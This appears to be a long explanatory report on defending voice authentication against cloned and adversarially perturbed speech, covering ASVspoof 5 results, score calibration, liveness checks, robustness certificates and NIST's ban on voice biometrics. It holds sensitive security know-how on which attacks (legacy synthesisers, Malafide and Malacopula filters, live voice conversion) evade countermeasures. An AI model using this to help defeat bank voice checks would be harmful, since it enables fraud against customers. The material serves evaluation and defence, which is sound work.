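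A team labelled T45 won both combined contests with one verifier and 12 countermeasures. In the open contest, the second-placed team used the lower of the verifier's and countermeasure's scores. The third-placed team raised the countermeasure's score to the power of 1,000 before multiplying it by the verifier's. On a scale from 0 to 1, this would turn 0.999 into 0.37 and 0.99 into 0.00004, so even a slight suspicion of spoofing could lead to rejection. Both methods make it hard for a convincing voice to compensate for signs of synthesis.

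The costs in the table use the threshold that turned out to be best on the evaluation data, which gave the systems an advantage that a bank does not have.

### An old synthesiser, adversarial filters and neural compression

Under restricted conditions, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, a legacy synthesiser that joins short pieces of recorded speech, and the easiest were two recent cloning systems. The training fakes all came from neural text-to-speech systems, so the countermeasures had probably learned the traces of neural synthesis, whereas the artefacts in MaryTTS speech are mostly at the joins between recordings. With pretrained networks, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks to detect, and the hardest was YourTTS, a publicly available cloning system, with a typical countermeasure cost of 0.33.

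The adversarial attacks added one or both of two filters to cloned speech: Malafide, designed to fool the countermeasure, and Malacopula, designed to fool the speaker verifier. Under restricted conditions, adding Malafide to one cloning system's speech substantially raised the detection cost. Malacopula had a larger effect on the combined systems, raising their typical cost by more than 0.1. Pretrained networks greatly reduced the difference between adversarial and ordinary attacks, though the adversarial ones were generally still harder to detect.

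Even without an attacker, compression can give genuine speech the artefacts that a countermeasure treats as evidence of a fake. Encodec, a neural audio codec, compresses speech and rebuilds the waveform with a neural network, much as a cloning system does. Under restricted conditions, Encodec raised the best countermeasure's detection cost to 0.35 and the second best's to 0.55. Under open conditions, the top three stayed below 0.2, but the median among the better half of entries was 0.26.

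The organisers left Encodec out of the combined contests because phone networks do not use it, so the cost of 0.07 does not reflect this problem. If calls or noise-reduction software come to use neural networks in the same way, signs of neural processing will no longer distinguish fake speech from a customer's. After Encodec, conventional codecs with the narrow frequency range of a traditional phone line were the hardest for countermeasures.

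### Why good results do not carry over

After the competition, Wang and colleagues invited the top five teams in the open countermeasure contest to test their systems on other collections. All but the winner accepted. The tests used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each collection. The table gives the equal error rates.

| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
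| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone transmission | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| Celebrities and politicians online | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

AASIST, with a tiny fraction of the newer systems' parameters, had an error rate of about 1% on ASVspoof 2019 after training on data from that collection, so the older tests were not inherently harder. The newer systems evidently learned features of the ASVspoof 5 recordings and attacks that were less useful elsewhere.

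More varied training data helped, but error rates remained too high. Wang and colleagues trained another countermeasure on different combinations of three ASVspoof collections and tested it on 14 sets. The best combination, which used two of the collections, reduced the equal error rate across all the sets combined to 12.65%. The rate was 1.6% on the easiest set and 25.9% on Codecfake, a collection of fakes made with neural codecs. Adding the third collection raised the overall rate to 14.09%.

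Work from 2026 has found the same problem with newer fakes. In *VoxENES 2026* (2026), eight existing detectors lost substantial accuracy on recent text-to-speech and voice conversion. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to WildSpoof, a 2026 competition for combined systems. Its countermeasure had an equal error rate of only 0.16% on data like its training data, but the combined system still had an average cost of 0.20 across the test sets. The entry described in *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) had a cost of 0.05 on the development set and 0.22 on the final set.

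Both teams trained on SpoofCeleb, which contains about 2.4 million synthetic recordings from 23 synthesis systems, according to *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026). A large training set therefore does not guarantee that a system will handle unfamiliar data.

Commercial products may do better. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), which comes from a vendor, cites an October 2026 test by the company Podonos in which 13 systems scored above 95%. If that score means accuracy, a system at 95% would still misclassify one recording in 20, and its error rate on a bank's own calls could be quite different.

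### When the threshold is fixed in advance

Team T45 had the best countermeasure in the open contest, with a minimum cost of 0.075. At the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, its cost was 1.0, the same as accepting every fake. The third-ranked team, T27, had a slightly higher minimum cost of 0.094 but a cost of only 0.138 at the fixed threshold.

The fixed threshold assumes that each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the recording is if it is genuine than if it is spoofed. A score of 0 means the recording is equally likely either way, and a negative score favours a spoof. With β = 1.9, accepting every recording that scores above −ln(1.9), or about −0.64, gives the lowest expected cost.

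T45 ranked genuine and fake speech very well, but its scores were on the wrong scale for the fixed threshold of −0.64. They ranged from 0 to 1, so the threshold accepted every recording, even those scored near 0, which the system rated as almost certainly fake.

This was easy to correct by converting the score to the right scale with ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the probability that the speech is genuine. A score of 0.1 becomes −2.2, which is below the threshold for acceptance, and 0.9 becomes 2.2, which is above it. Wang and colleagues found that this conversion greatly reduced T45's costs. T27 had used a more general method, which fits the conversion to recordings whose correct answers are known.

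The T45 team may have been able to build a usable system despite this result, because the competition ranked entries by minimum cost and encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them. Other entries also did poorly at the fixed threshold, where 15 of the 34 in the open countermeasure contest did no better than accepting everything.

A bank would notice if its countermeasure accepted every test fake, but it could more easily miss a smaller shift in the scores. Suppose the scores of genuine and fake speech follow normal curves of equal width, and the bank sets the threshold where both error rates are 3%. A new phone codec then lowers every score by one standard deviation. The equal error rate is still 3%, but at the old threshold the countermeasure now rejects 19% of genuine callers and accepts 0.2% of fakes. If the scores rise by the same amount instead, it accepts 19% of fakes and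 rejects only 0.2% of genuine callers, so customer complaints are unlikely to alert the bank.

Recalibrating on recent calls can correct such a shift if the bank knows which were genuine. It does not help if a new cloning system produces speech that the countermeasure cannot distinguish from a real voice. A bank should therefore measure both kinds of error at the threshold it uses, with its own phone lines and recent clones.

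### Liveness checks, random phrases and the caller's device

A liveness check tests whether a person is speaking into the microphone at that moment. It may detect the distortion that a loudspeaker adds, or the small bursts of breath that reach a nearby microphone on sounds such as "p". These signs can expose a recording played aloud, though the replay detector in the experiments with universal perturbations missed more than a third of such attacks.

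Real-time voice cloning gets around much of this. An attacker can feed converted speech directly into a call, so there is no loudspeaker to detect. The combined contests in ASVspoof 5 assumed this kind of attack, so their results don't show how well systems detect playback in a room. Phone lines also remove much of the low-frequency sound that breath bursts produce. A bank's own app can record better audio and use the phone's other sensors, but an attacker who controls the phone may be able to feed the app false data.

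In another kind of liveness check, the caller has to do something that a voice converter may handle badly, such as humming or whispering. This could work against a particular converter but may fail against its next version. The task can also make the customer harder to recognise, as whispering does.

Asking callers to say a random phrase stops simple replay but not text-to-speech or live voice conversion, which can produce any words. A strict time limit might catch a slow system, but it might also reject real customers who hesitate or whose calls are delayed. The reporters got past the checks at HSBC and Lloyds, but both banks used a fixed phrase, so those cases don't show how much a random one would have helped. The case against relying on random phrases is based on how cloning works rather than on a success rate measured at a bank.

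A random phrase is still useful as part of a larger check because it forces the attacker to generate speech during the call, which a countermeasure can then check for artefacts. Live conversion has little time to process each sound, which may make artefacts more likely. ASVspoof 5 included voice conversion but did not test whether a time limit made the converted speech easier to detect.

Signals from the caller's device or phone network do not depend on the voice, so better cloning does not weaken them. The weakest is the displayed phone number, which a caller can fake. A secret key stored in the bank's app is much stronger, because the app can use it to prove that the registered phone is present without revealing the key. This would stop an attacker who has a perfect voice clone but not the phone, though not someone who steals the phone while it is unlocked or persuades the customer to approve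 the request.

In the BBC's test of Santander and Halifax, the reporter used her registered phone, so the test did not show that a cloned voice would have worked from any other number. Calling the customer back on the registered number would expose a caller who had only faked that number, but not one who had persuaded the phone company to transfer it to another phone.

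## Proving that a small change cannot flip the decision

When a developer attacks a classifier and fails to fool it, a different attack may still succeed. A robustness certificate rules this out for all changes up to a stated size. If F(x) is the decision on a recording x, a certificate of radius R guarantees that

F(x + δ) = F(x) for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R

The guarantee holds however the attacker finds δ, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that ordinary defences mostly respond to particular attacks, and that an attacker needs only one method the developer did not consider.

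Two common measures of the size ‖δ‖ are the largest change to any single sample and the total size, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). A limit on the total size allows a large change to a few samples or a tiny change to all of them. Changing each of 16,000 samples by 0.001 gives a total size of 0.126.

A proof can fail even when no attack exists, because the mathematics usually involves approximations. The share of recordings that are safe is therefore at least the share with a certificate and at most the share that survives known attacks. The gap between these limits can be wide.

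### Calculating bounds through the whole pipeline

One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate bounds on the classifier's outputs that hold for every permitted perturbation. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this for speech with a program called PROVER. A sample with value sᵢ can be perturbed to any value between sᵢ − ε and sᵢ + ε. PROVER carries these intervals through the calculation of log-mel features and then through the neural network. For each incorrect word, it then calculates the smallest possible value of the correct word's score minus that word's score. If all these values are above zero, no permitted perturbation can change the answer.

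Some steps only add values together or multiply them by fixed numbers, and PROVER handles these exactly. The harder steps are the squaring that turns amplitudes into energy and the logarithm that follows. PROVER encloses each of these curves between two straight lines. For a value x between l and u, the lines for the square are

(l + u)·x − ((l + u)/2)² ≤ x² ≤ (l + u)·x − l·u

The upper line joins the ends of the curve, and the lower line is parallel to the upper one and touches the curve in the middle. For x between 1 and 3, the lines give 4x − 4 ≤ x² ≤ 4x − 3.

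Suppose a later step computes x² − 4x. The two lines bound the result between −4 and −3, which is its exact range. A simpler method would keep only the smallest and largest value of each quantity, so x² would lie between 1 and 9 and 4x between 4 and 12. It would then bound their difference only between −11 and 5, because it doesn't track that both depend on the same x.

Two lines also bound the logarithm, but here the line that joins the ends of the curve lies below it. The lower line for the square also has to be adjusted to stay above zero, since a negative number has no logarithm.

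Ryou and colleagues tested an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control how much information it carries from one frame to the next. The gates multiply two curved functions, which produces a curved surface, and no simple formula gives the best plane below it. PROVER therefore picks 100 points on the surface and fits a plane beneath them. The surface may still dip below the plane between those points, so PROVER calculates the deepest dip exactly and lowers the plane by that amount.

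PROVER repeats this with points from different parts of the surface to get five planes, then searches for the mixture that gives the best final result. In a small worked example, the best single planes gave a smallest score difference of −0.11, which proves nothing. The mixture gave 0.01, which is enough for a certificate.

### A third of one step in a 16-bit file

Ryou and colleagues tested PROVER on a network that recognised the 35 words of Speech Commands with 80% accuracy. They measured perturbations in decibels relative to the loudest sample in the recording. PROVER certified 75% of the tested recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. They tested only recordings that the network classified correctly without a perturbation, so the certified shares of all recordings would be about 60% and 37%.

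A level of −100 dB means that

20 · log₁₀(ε / peak) = −100, so ε / peak = 10⁻⁵ = 0.00001

Ordinary 16-bit audio stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. If the loudest sample is at full scale, the largest permitted change is 32,767 × 0.00001, or about 0.33, which is a third of the smallest change a 16-bit file can contain. In a quieter recording, the limit would be smaller. The attacks used to test the adversarially trained keyword spotters changed samples by up to 0.0015 on a scale from −1 to 1, 150 times the full-scale limit.

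PROVER did better on an easier task, recognising ten spoken digits. A simpler version with single planes certified 70% of recordings at −80 dB, which is about three steps of 16-bit audio at full scale. Replacing the lines for the square and the logarithm with plain intervals reduced this to 20%.

Longer inputs are harder to certify because the approximation errors grow from frame to frame. In a separate test on images, which the network read in strips, PROVER certified 91% of images cut into four strips but only 63% of those cut into seven. The spoken digits averaged about 15 frames, whereas a keyword spotter with a new frame every 10 milliseconds processes about 98 frames for one second of audio.

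### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a recording, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. It does not trace the network's calculations, and it works with almost any network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that it scales to larger models and datasets than exact methods.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each sample, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. A perturbation shifts all the noisy copies by δ. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the shifted copies are distributed almost like the original ones, so the label's probability cannot fall much. In the worst case it falls to

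Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the total size, Φ(z) is again the share of a normal curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. The label keeps its majority while this is above one half, which is true for every perturbation smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, if σ is 0.01 and 90% of noisy copies get the same label, R is 0.01 × 1.28, or about 0.013.

Voting suits keyword spotting and speaker verification because they have few possible answers, but it works poorly for whole transcripts. Olivier and Raj (2021) found in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that 100 noisy copies of one utterance typically produced 100 different transcriptions, so they had to combine the results word by word.

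*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the 12-class version of Speech Commands. The researchers used 5,074 one-second test clips and a convolutional network trained with added noise. For each clip, they used 100 noisy copies to select a label and another 10,000 to measure how often the network chose that label. The table gives the share of clips that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a radius above zero. The last column compares the power of the speech with that of a perturbation at the median radius.

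| Noise σ | Correct and certified | Median radius | Speech power ÷ perturbation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.007996 | 250 million |
| 0.005 | 92.55% | 0.015993 | 62 million |
| 0.01 | 92.65% | 0.031986 | 16 million |
| 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.063972 | 3.9 million |

### Why the median radius is always 3.2 times the noise

Nobody can know p exactly from a finite number of copies, so Park and colleagues used a value that p is very unlikely to be below. They accepted a failure level of 0.001, which means that the procedure may overstate the radius for at most one clip in 1,000 on average. When all n copies agree, the lowest plausible p is the one that would produce such a unanimous vote only once in 1,000 times:

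pⁿ = 0.001, so p = 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.99931

The median radius in the first row is the largest that 10,000 copies can certify, because Φ⁻¹(0.99931) is about 3.1986 and 3.1986 × 0.0025 = 0.007996. The other three medians are also 3.1986 times the noise, so the typical clip produced a unanimous vote at every noise level. The real safe distance may be larger, but 10,000 copies are too few to prove it.

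Adding more copies increases the radius slowly. With 100,000 unanimous copies, it would rise only to 3.81σ, an increase of 19%, and doubling the original radius would take nearly 90 billion copies. Louder noise increases the radius without extra computation. Accuracy hardly changed between the quietest and loudest noise in the table, so Park and colleagues could probably have certified larger perturbations. At some noise level the network would stop recognising the words, but their experiment did not reach that level.

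Louder noise can certify larger changes, but only up to a point. In a one-second clip, the noise has a total size of about √16,000 × σ, or 126σ, while the certificate covers changes of at most 3.2σ. The noise therefore has about 1,560 times the power of the largest perturbation the certificate covers. In the purification tests, the speech was about 300 times as powerful as the FakeBob perturbation. To certify a one-second clip against a change of that size, a developer would have to add noise about five times as powerful as the speech, and the network would have to recognise nearly every noisy copy correctly.

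The certificate applies to the vote, so a device has to take the vote to benefit from it. A spotter that makes ten decisions a second would have to run its network 101,000 times a second to repeat the procedure in the experiment. A unanimous vote of 100 copies would certify 1.5σ, nearly half as much, but it would still take at least 100 times the usual computation, which is hard to justify on a battery-powered device.

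### Noise on the waveform and noise on the features

The developer can also add the noise after converting the sound to log-mel features. The formula for R stays the same, but the guarantee is now that no small change to the table of features alters the decision. This guarantee may not hold for small changes to the sound, which the attacker controls, because they can cause large changes to the table.

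A certificate for the features may not cover small changes to the waveform, partly because the features are computed with a logarithm. If a perturbation raises the energy of a nearly silent frequency band from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the natural logarithm rises by 4.6. Adding the same energy to a band with an energy of 1 would raise the logarithm by only about 0.0001. A perturbation too quiet to hear can therefore move the features far outside the certified region by adding a little energy to a nearly silent band. To turn a feature certificate into a waveform certificate, a developer would have to prove how far each waveform change can move the features, as PROVER does.

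The scores for the two kinds of certificate don't show which system is harder to attack, because the same σ is a different amount of noise on the features than on the waveform, and the guarantees cover different changes. At σ = 0.02, Park and colleagues certified 91.59% of keyword clips with noise on the features and 92.10% with noise on the waveform. On a collection of environmental sounds, the order was reversed, with 68.42% for the features and 65.53% for the waveform.

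The strength of the guarantee a given radius provides also depends on the recording's loudness and length. At σ = 0.0025, the median radius for the environmental sounds was also 0.007996, but those clips were five seconds long and so contained five times as much energy. The certified perturbation was therefore five times weaker relative to the whole recording.

Processing the audio after adding noise can also change what the certificate covers. When Park and colleagues limited every noisy sample to the range from −1 to 1, the share of certified keyword clips at σ = 0.0025 fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. Their figures imply that they had scaled the clips to an average level of 1, so the limit probably cut off much of the speech itself. The resulting certificate is valid for a classifier that includes this step and does not cover a product that leaves it out.

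### Certifying the nearest enrolled voice

A speaker recogniser often has no fixed list of labels to vote on, because a bank, for example, adds new customers without retraining the network. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages the embeddings of the noisy copies. Its certificate guarantees that the same enrolled person remains the closest match.

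Let g(x) be the average embedding, c₁ the reference of the closest enrolled speaker and c₂ the reference of the next closest. Both references have length 1. The certificate is

φ = ½ + g(x)·(c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖)

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(φ)

The dot multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds the results, as in the cosine score. Suppose the two references are at right angles and g(x) scores 0.7 against the first and 0.1 against the second. Then φ is 0.71 and R is 0.56σ. Even a perfect match, with scores of 1 and 0, would give only 1.05σ, while a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies can certify 3.81σ. Korzh and colleagues confirm that smoothing a classifier with a fixed list of speakers gives larger radii, but their embedding method does not need such a classifier.

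One experiment used 1,118 enrolled VoxCeleb speakers, with five recordings each, and three-second test clips from 118 speakers. With σ = 0.01 and up to 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radii for an ECAPA-TDNN network reached about 0.005. A change of that size, spread evenly over a clip's 48,000 samples, is about 0.00002 per sample, or three quarters of a step in 16-bit audio. In the AS2T tests, attacks on a different ECAPA-TDNN verifier almost always succeeded with changes of up to 0.0008 per sample, about 35 times as much.

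Smoothing also made the networks less accurate. The equal error rate rose from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for a network from the Pyannote toolkit. Calculating the certificate took about 120 seconds for ECAPA-TDNN and 30 seconds for the Pyannote network, so a caller would spend much longer waiting than saying the passphrase.

The statistical guarantee is weaker than it first appears. The method has to estimate the distance to every enrolled speaker, and any of these estimates may be wrong. Korzh and colleagues give the overall error probability as

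q = 1 − (1 − α)^(K + 1)

where α is the failure level for each estimate and K is the number of enrolled speakers. With their default settings of α = 0.001 and K = 1,118, q is about 0.67. This is a limit on the error rate, and the actual rate is probably much lower, but a guarantee that may fail two times in three is not worth much. It would be easy to repair. Setting α to about one in a million would bring the total back to roughly 0.001 and would require about twice as many copies for equally precise estimates.

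### From the nearest voice to a yes or no

The certificate covers speaker identification, and Korzh and colleagues state that their method cannot be applied directly to speaker verification. A bank verifying a caller compares the caller's voice with one customer's and checks the similarity against a threshold, so there is no second-closest voice from which to calculate φ.

Other forms of smoothing could deal with this. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) certifies matches between perceptual hashes, compact summaries used to recognise copies of the same image. The method keeps the stored reference fixed, adds noise to the new item and takes a vote on whether the two match. The radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p). A bank could use the same procedure with a stored voiceprint and a new call, treating "accept" and "reject" as the two labels. The published guarantee is that an attacker cannot turn a match into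 a non-match, but the formula applies equally to turning a rejection into an acceptance, which matters more to a bank.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead limits how far a perturbation can move an embedding. For a perturbation of size ε, the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed embeddings is at least

2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

where S measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar the embeddings of noisy copies are to the embedding of the clean input. Suppose a stranger's recording has a cosine score of 0.10 against the customer and the threshold is 0.42. These scores correspond to angles of 84 and 65 degrees, so the attacker has to turn the embedding by at least 19 degrees. A certificate that its similarity to the original stays above 0.945 would rule this out. If S is 0.99, the formula gives such a certificate for perturbations up to 0.41σ. At σ = 0.01, this is about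 0.004, close to what Korzh and colleagues obtained.

Both papers present general methods and do not test them on voices, so they show how a certificate for speaker verification could work but not how many calls would get one. Park and colleagues' certificate for keyword spotting is the newest one measured on speech in either task.

### A stable decision can be the wrong one

Supporters of certificates as a security measure argue that they end the cycle in which new attacks break each defence. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet provide security, because they show only that nearby recordings get the same decision, which may be wrong. For example, a keyword spotter that never triggers would have a certificate of unlimited size for every recording.

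Researchers avoid this problem by counting only correct answers, which they can identify because they know who was speaking. A bank does not know, and an attacker may have changed the recording before the bank receives it. Suppose the bank accepts a call and certifies the decision with a radius of 0.005. If the caller added a perturbation no larger than that, the bank would also have accepted the original recording. If the perturbation was larger, the certificate does not show whether it changed the decision. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacked recording can have a certificate too.

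The size of the perturbation is therefore crucial. This table compares the median certificates for keyword spotting with some actual changes to a recording. The attacks targeted different classifiers, so the table compares only sizes. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) describes the quietest attack. A trained network produced perturbations that made a speaker recogniser misidentify 99.2% of test recordings.

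| Change to the recording | Speech power ÷ power of the change |
|---|---|
| Median certificate at σ = 0.0025 | 250 million |
| Median certificate at σ = 0.02 | 3.9 million |
| Perturbations in *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* | up to 525,000 |
| Turning the volume up by 1% | 10,000 |
| FakeBob in the purification tests | about 300 |
| Music as loud as the person saying "Alexa" | about 1 |

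Every attack in the table changes the audio by more than the certificates cover, and so does a harmless 1% change in volume. Such a volume change would not necessarily fool the classifier, but the proof does not rule it out. Playing a file through a loudspeaker in a room alters the audio far more, so a certificate for the file does not apply when it is played aloud.

Larger radii would not help against cloned or replayed speech. A clone is a new recording that differs from every recording of the customer at almost every sample, just as two genuine recordings of the same sentence differ from each other. If a verifier accepts the clone, smoothing would certify that decision as it would for the customer, and a better clone would tend to get a larger certified radius. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot certify speaker recognition against deepfakes. Larger radii would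 also not protect keyword spotting against ultrasound, lasers or television advertisements, because the signal that reaches the detector contains the wake word.

### What defenders of certificates can reply

Defenders of these proofs can answer that no security measure stops every attack, and that a proof with clear limits is better than a defence that merely hasn't failed yet. The field's history supports them. Olivier and Raj report that strong or specially adapted attacks broke the vast majority of proposed defences, and that only adversarial training, noise-based methods and mathematical proofs lasted. A bank could use a countermeasure against cloned voices and a certificate against perturbations, including small ones meant to get a cloned voice past the countermeasure.

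This is a good argument for continuing the research, but a weaker one for relying on present certificates. The proofs for speech cover changes of up to a few steps of 16-bit audio, while the attacks that worked used larger changes. An attacker who can make a change ten times as large has no reason to stay within the limit.

Smoothing may protect a system well beyond the radius that anyone can prove. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks…*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) combined smoothing with a vocoder, a network that rebuilds the waveform from its features. Against attackers who took the defence into account, speaker identification accuracy averaged 93%, compared with 52% for the undefended system. Olivier and Raj found that attackers needed perturbations about ten times as large to make their smoothed speech recogniser produce even part of a chosen sentence.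 Korzh and colleagues found that their networks withstood much larger perturbations in tests than they could certify, though they caution that stronger attacks exist. These results are a good reason to use noise as a defence, but they come from known attacks, so they do not provide the assurance that a certificate does.

A certificate also applies to only one recording. Certifying 92% of a test set does not guarantee anything about tomorrow's calls, even from the same customers. Some researchers have started to replace these separate guarantees with a statistical guarantee for a whole population of inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes a 2025 method which ensures that, with high probability, any input classified with more than a chosen confidence also has at least a chosen radius. This would be more useful to a bank than a proof about recordings it already has, provided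 that future calls resemble those used to establish the guarantee, which an attacker's calls may not.

Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate more useful in practice than an issued one, and call it the only reliable information that current methods give about a particular input. A bank could ask a security question whenever small amounts of noise change the verifier's decision. This check would flag some real customers on bad lines, and it would miss a good voice clone. The bank should also keep the certificates secret, because they would show an attacker which changes are too small to be worth trying.

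## Whether voice should still be used to authenticate people

None of the defences so far stops every good voice clone, and the US government does not let its agencies use voices to authenticate people online. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63B-4 (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), states, "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." Banks do not have to follow this rule, and many have used voice checks for years.

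### What the federal rule requires

NIST lets agencies use other biometrics, such as faces and fingerprints, but only together with a physical authenticator, like a phone or smart card that holds a secret key. The agency must also offer an alternative without biometrics. The system may accept at most one ordinary stranger in 10,000 in every demographic group, with the same threshold for everyone. It should also wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine attempts.

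Many speaker verifiers would fail to meet these accuracy limits even without the ban. If scores follow normal distributions, meeting both limits requires an equal error rate of about 0.37%. The best networks achieve that on VoxCeleb, but none of the single networks that Barahona and colleagues tested on NIST's 2024 recordings came close.

Meeting the limit for every group is harder still. In the earlier example of a 1% system, one group's scores were half a standard deviation higher than everyone else's. To give that group the same protection, a bank would have to raise the threshold by the same amount for all its customers. False rejects in the other groups would then rise from 17.5% to 33%.

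Temoshok and colleagues give several reasons for limiting biometrics of every kind. The false accept rate does not account for deliberate impersonation, biometric characteristics are not secret, and few systems can revoke a biometric as they would a password. These reasons apply to faces too, yet NIST allows face recognition if the system also detects fakes. The section gives no specific reason for banning voice, but NIST may have had less confidence in the detection of fake speech than of fake faces.

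When a central server compares biometrics, it must first authenticate the device that captures them and then receive the data over a protected channel. An ordinary phone call would also fail this condition, because a bank that answers a call from any landline neither authenticates the phone nor receives the voice over a protected channel.

The ban applies to US federal systems that authenticate people over a network, but not to entry to buildings. It also appears to let agencies compare callers with recordings of known fraudsters, since that is not authentication. National security systems are exempt unless the responsible officials approve the rules for them, and private organisations can follow the guideline voluntarily.

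### What other standards and regulators require

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test defences against presentation attacks, in which somebody presents a fake to the system's sensor, for example by playing a recording into a microphone. NIST recommends testing under this standard, with a success rate below 7% for attacks. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a tester needs 42 failed attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 7%.

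Some voice products have passed tests based on the standard. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that the testing company iBeta evaluated a Veridas product against "level 1" attacks, and that the product had to block all of them to pass. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but a bank also needs to know how the product handles newer clones and speech fed directly into a call, which NIST treats separately as an injection attack.

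The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, takes a much more favourable view of voice than NIST does. Its *Telebiometric authentication using speaker recognition* (2026) presents the technology as a way to reduce fraud and sets requirements for each part of a system. A supplier could therefore follow this recommendation and still have a product that US agencies are not allowed to use for authentication.

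The European payment law PSD2 requires multi-factor authentication, meaning at least two different kinds of proof, and does not exclude voice as one of them. In a 2022 presentation covered in Biometric Update's *Nuance shares voice biometrics fraud prevention successes in EAB talk*, the supplier Nuance promoted voice as a more convenient way to meet the requirement. The opinion article *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* (Jakimenko, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act lacks the rules on identity verification that banks need.

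### Three withdrawals and a new product

Three large technology companies have withdrawn voice authentication services since mid-2025, and one of them has announced a new one.

| Service | What happened | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google Speaker ID | Removed from Google's website in July 2025 | None in its release notes |
| Microsoft Azure speaker recognition | Retired on 30 September 2025 | None in its retirement notice |
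| Amazon Connect Voice ID | Ended on 20 May 2026 | Only that it had considered the decision carefully |
| Voice biometrics in Microsoft Dynamics 365 | Announced for September 2026 | Less fraud and lower staff costs |

Google Cloud launched Speaker ID in 2021, promising to spare callers "tedious and circuitous authentication processes". Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX release notes*, which cover its software for automated conversations, do not mention Speaker ID's withdrawal in the entries from April 2024 to December 2025. In April 2025, they announce that customers can create personalised voices by voice cloning.

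Amazon's cloud division, AWS, stopped accepting new customers for its Voice ID service a year before closing it. The *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) suggested replacing it with either a product from the voice security company Pindrop or one-time codes sent by text message, so AWS did not advise customers to give up voice altogether.

Consultants have offered more specific explanations. Simon Marchand told Biometric Update that Amazon lacked expertise and had invested too little. Matt Smallman, interviewed for *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025), said the Amazon and Google products were cheap but did not meet the needs of large banks. He also said the risk to the companies' reputations grew as synthetic speech became harder to detect. These explanations are plausible, but neither company has confirmed them.

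Smallman also said the products lacked the fraudster watchlists and synthetic speech detection that top banks need. That is at least incomplete for Amazon, because AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* describes both. However, Amazon's product checked for recorded or synthetic speech only if the company using it had switched on fraud detection.

Microsoft's position is less clear. It bought Nuance in 2022, when, according to Mitchell, Nuance held 80% to 90% of the market. Smallman said in August 2025 that Nuance's product, Gatekeeper, had not officially been on sale since July 2024, although companies were still buying it. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* says support ends in December 2025 for Gatekeeper's cloud version and in June 2026 for its on-premises version. Resemble AI sells a competing product, and Microsoft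 has not confirmed those dates.

Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice dated 12 August, announced that voice biometrics would become generally available on 15 September. A day later, Microsoft gave 31 August as the date of a public preview. The feature can check callers who speak to a person or to an AI agent, with optional one-time codes and security questions. Microsoft had already offered a preview of Gatekeeper within Dynamics, so the 2026 feature may simply replace Gatekeeper rather than signal a change of mind about voice.

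The large cloud companies' withdrawals do not mean that the technology is disappearing, because other companies are still investing in it. *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B* (Singal, 2026) reports a $25 million investment in Modulate and a forecast of almost 5.5 billion voice detection checks a year by 2028. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Pindrop and others have added fraud checks that continue throughout a call.

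### Which banks and agencies still use it

It is hard to establish which banks and public agencies still use voice checks in late 2026. Organisations announce new services more readily than closures, and Lloyds, Chase and AIB describe their voice checks on undated web pages. The evidence for other named organisations has dates, but it is older.

| Organisation | Evidence of use | Date |
|---|---|---|
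| National Australia Bank | Launched VoiceID | November 2019 |
| NatWest, United Kingdom | Reported a financial return from voice biometrics | 2022 |
| Centrelink and the Australian Taxation Office | Used Nuance's verifier when a journalist tested Centrelink | 2023 |
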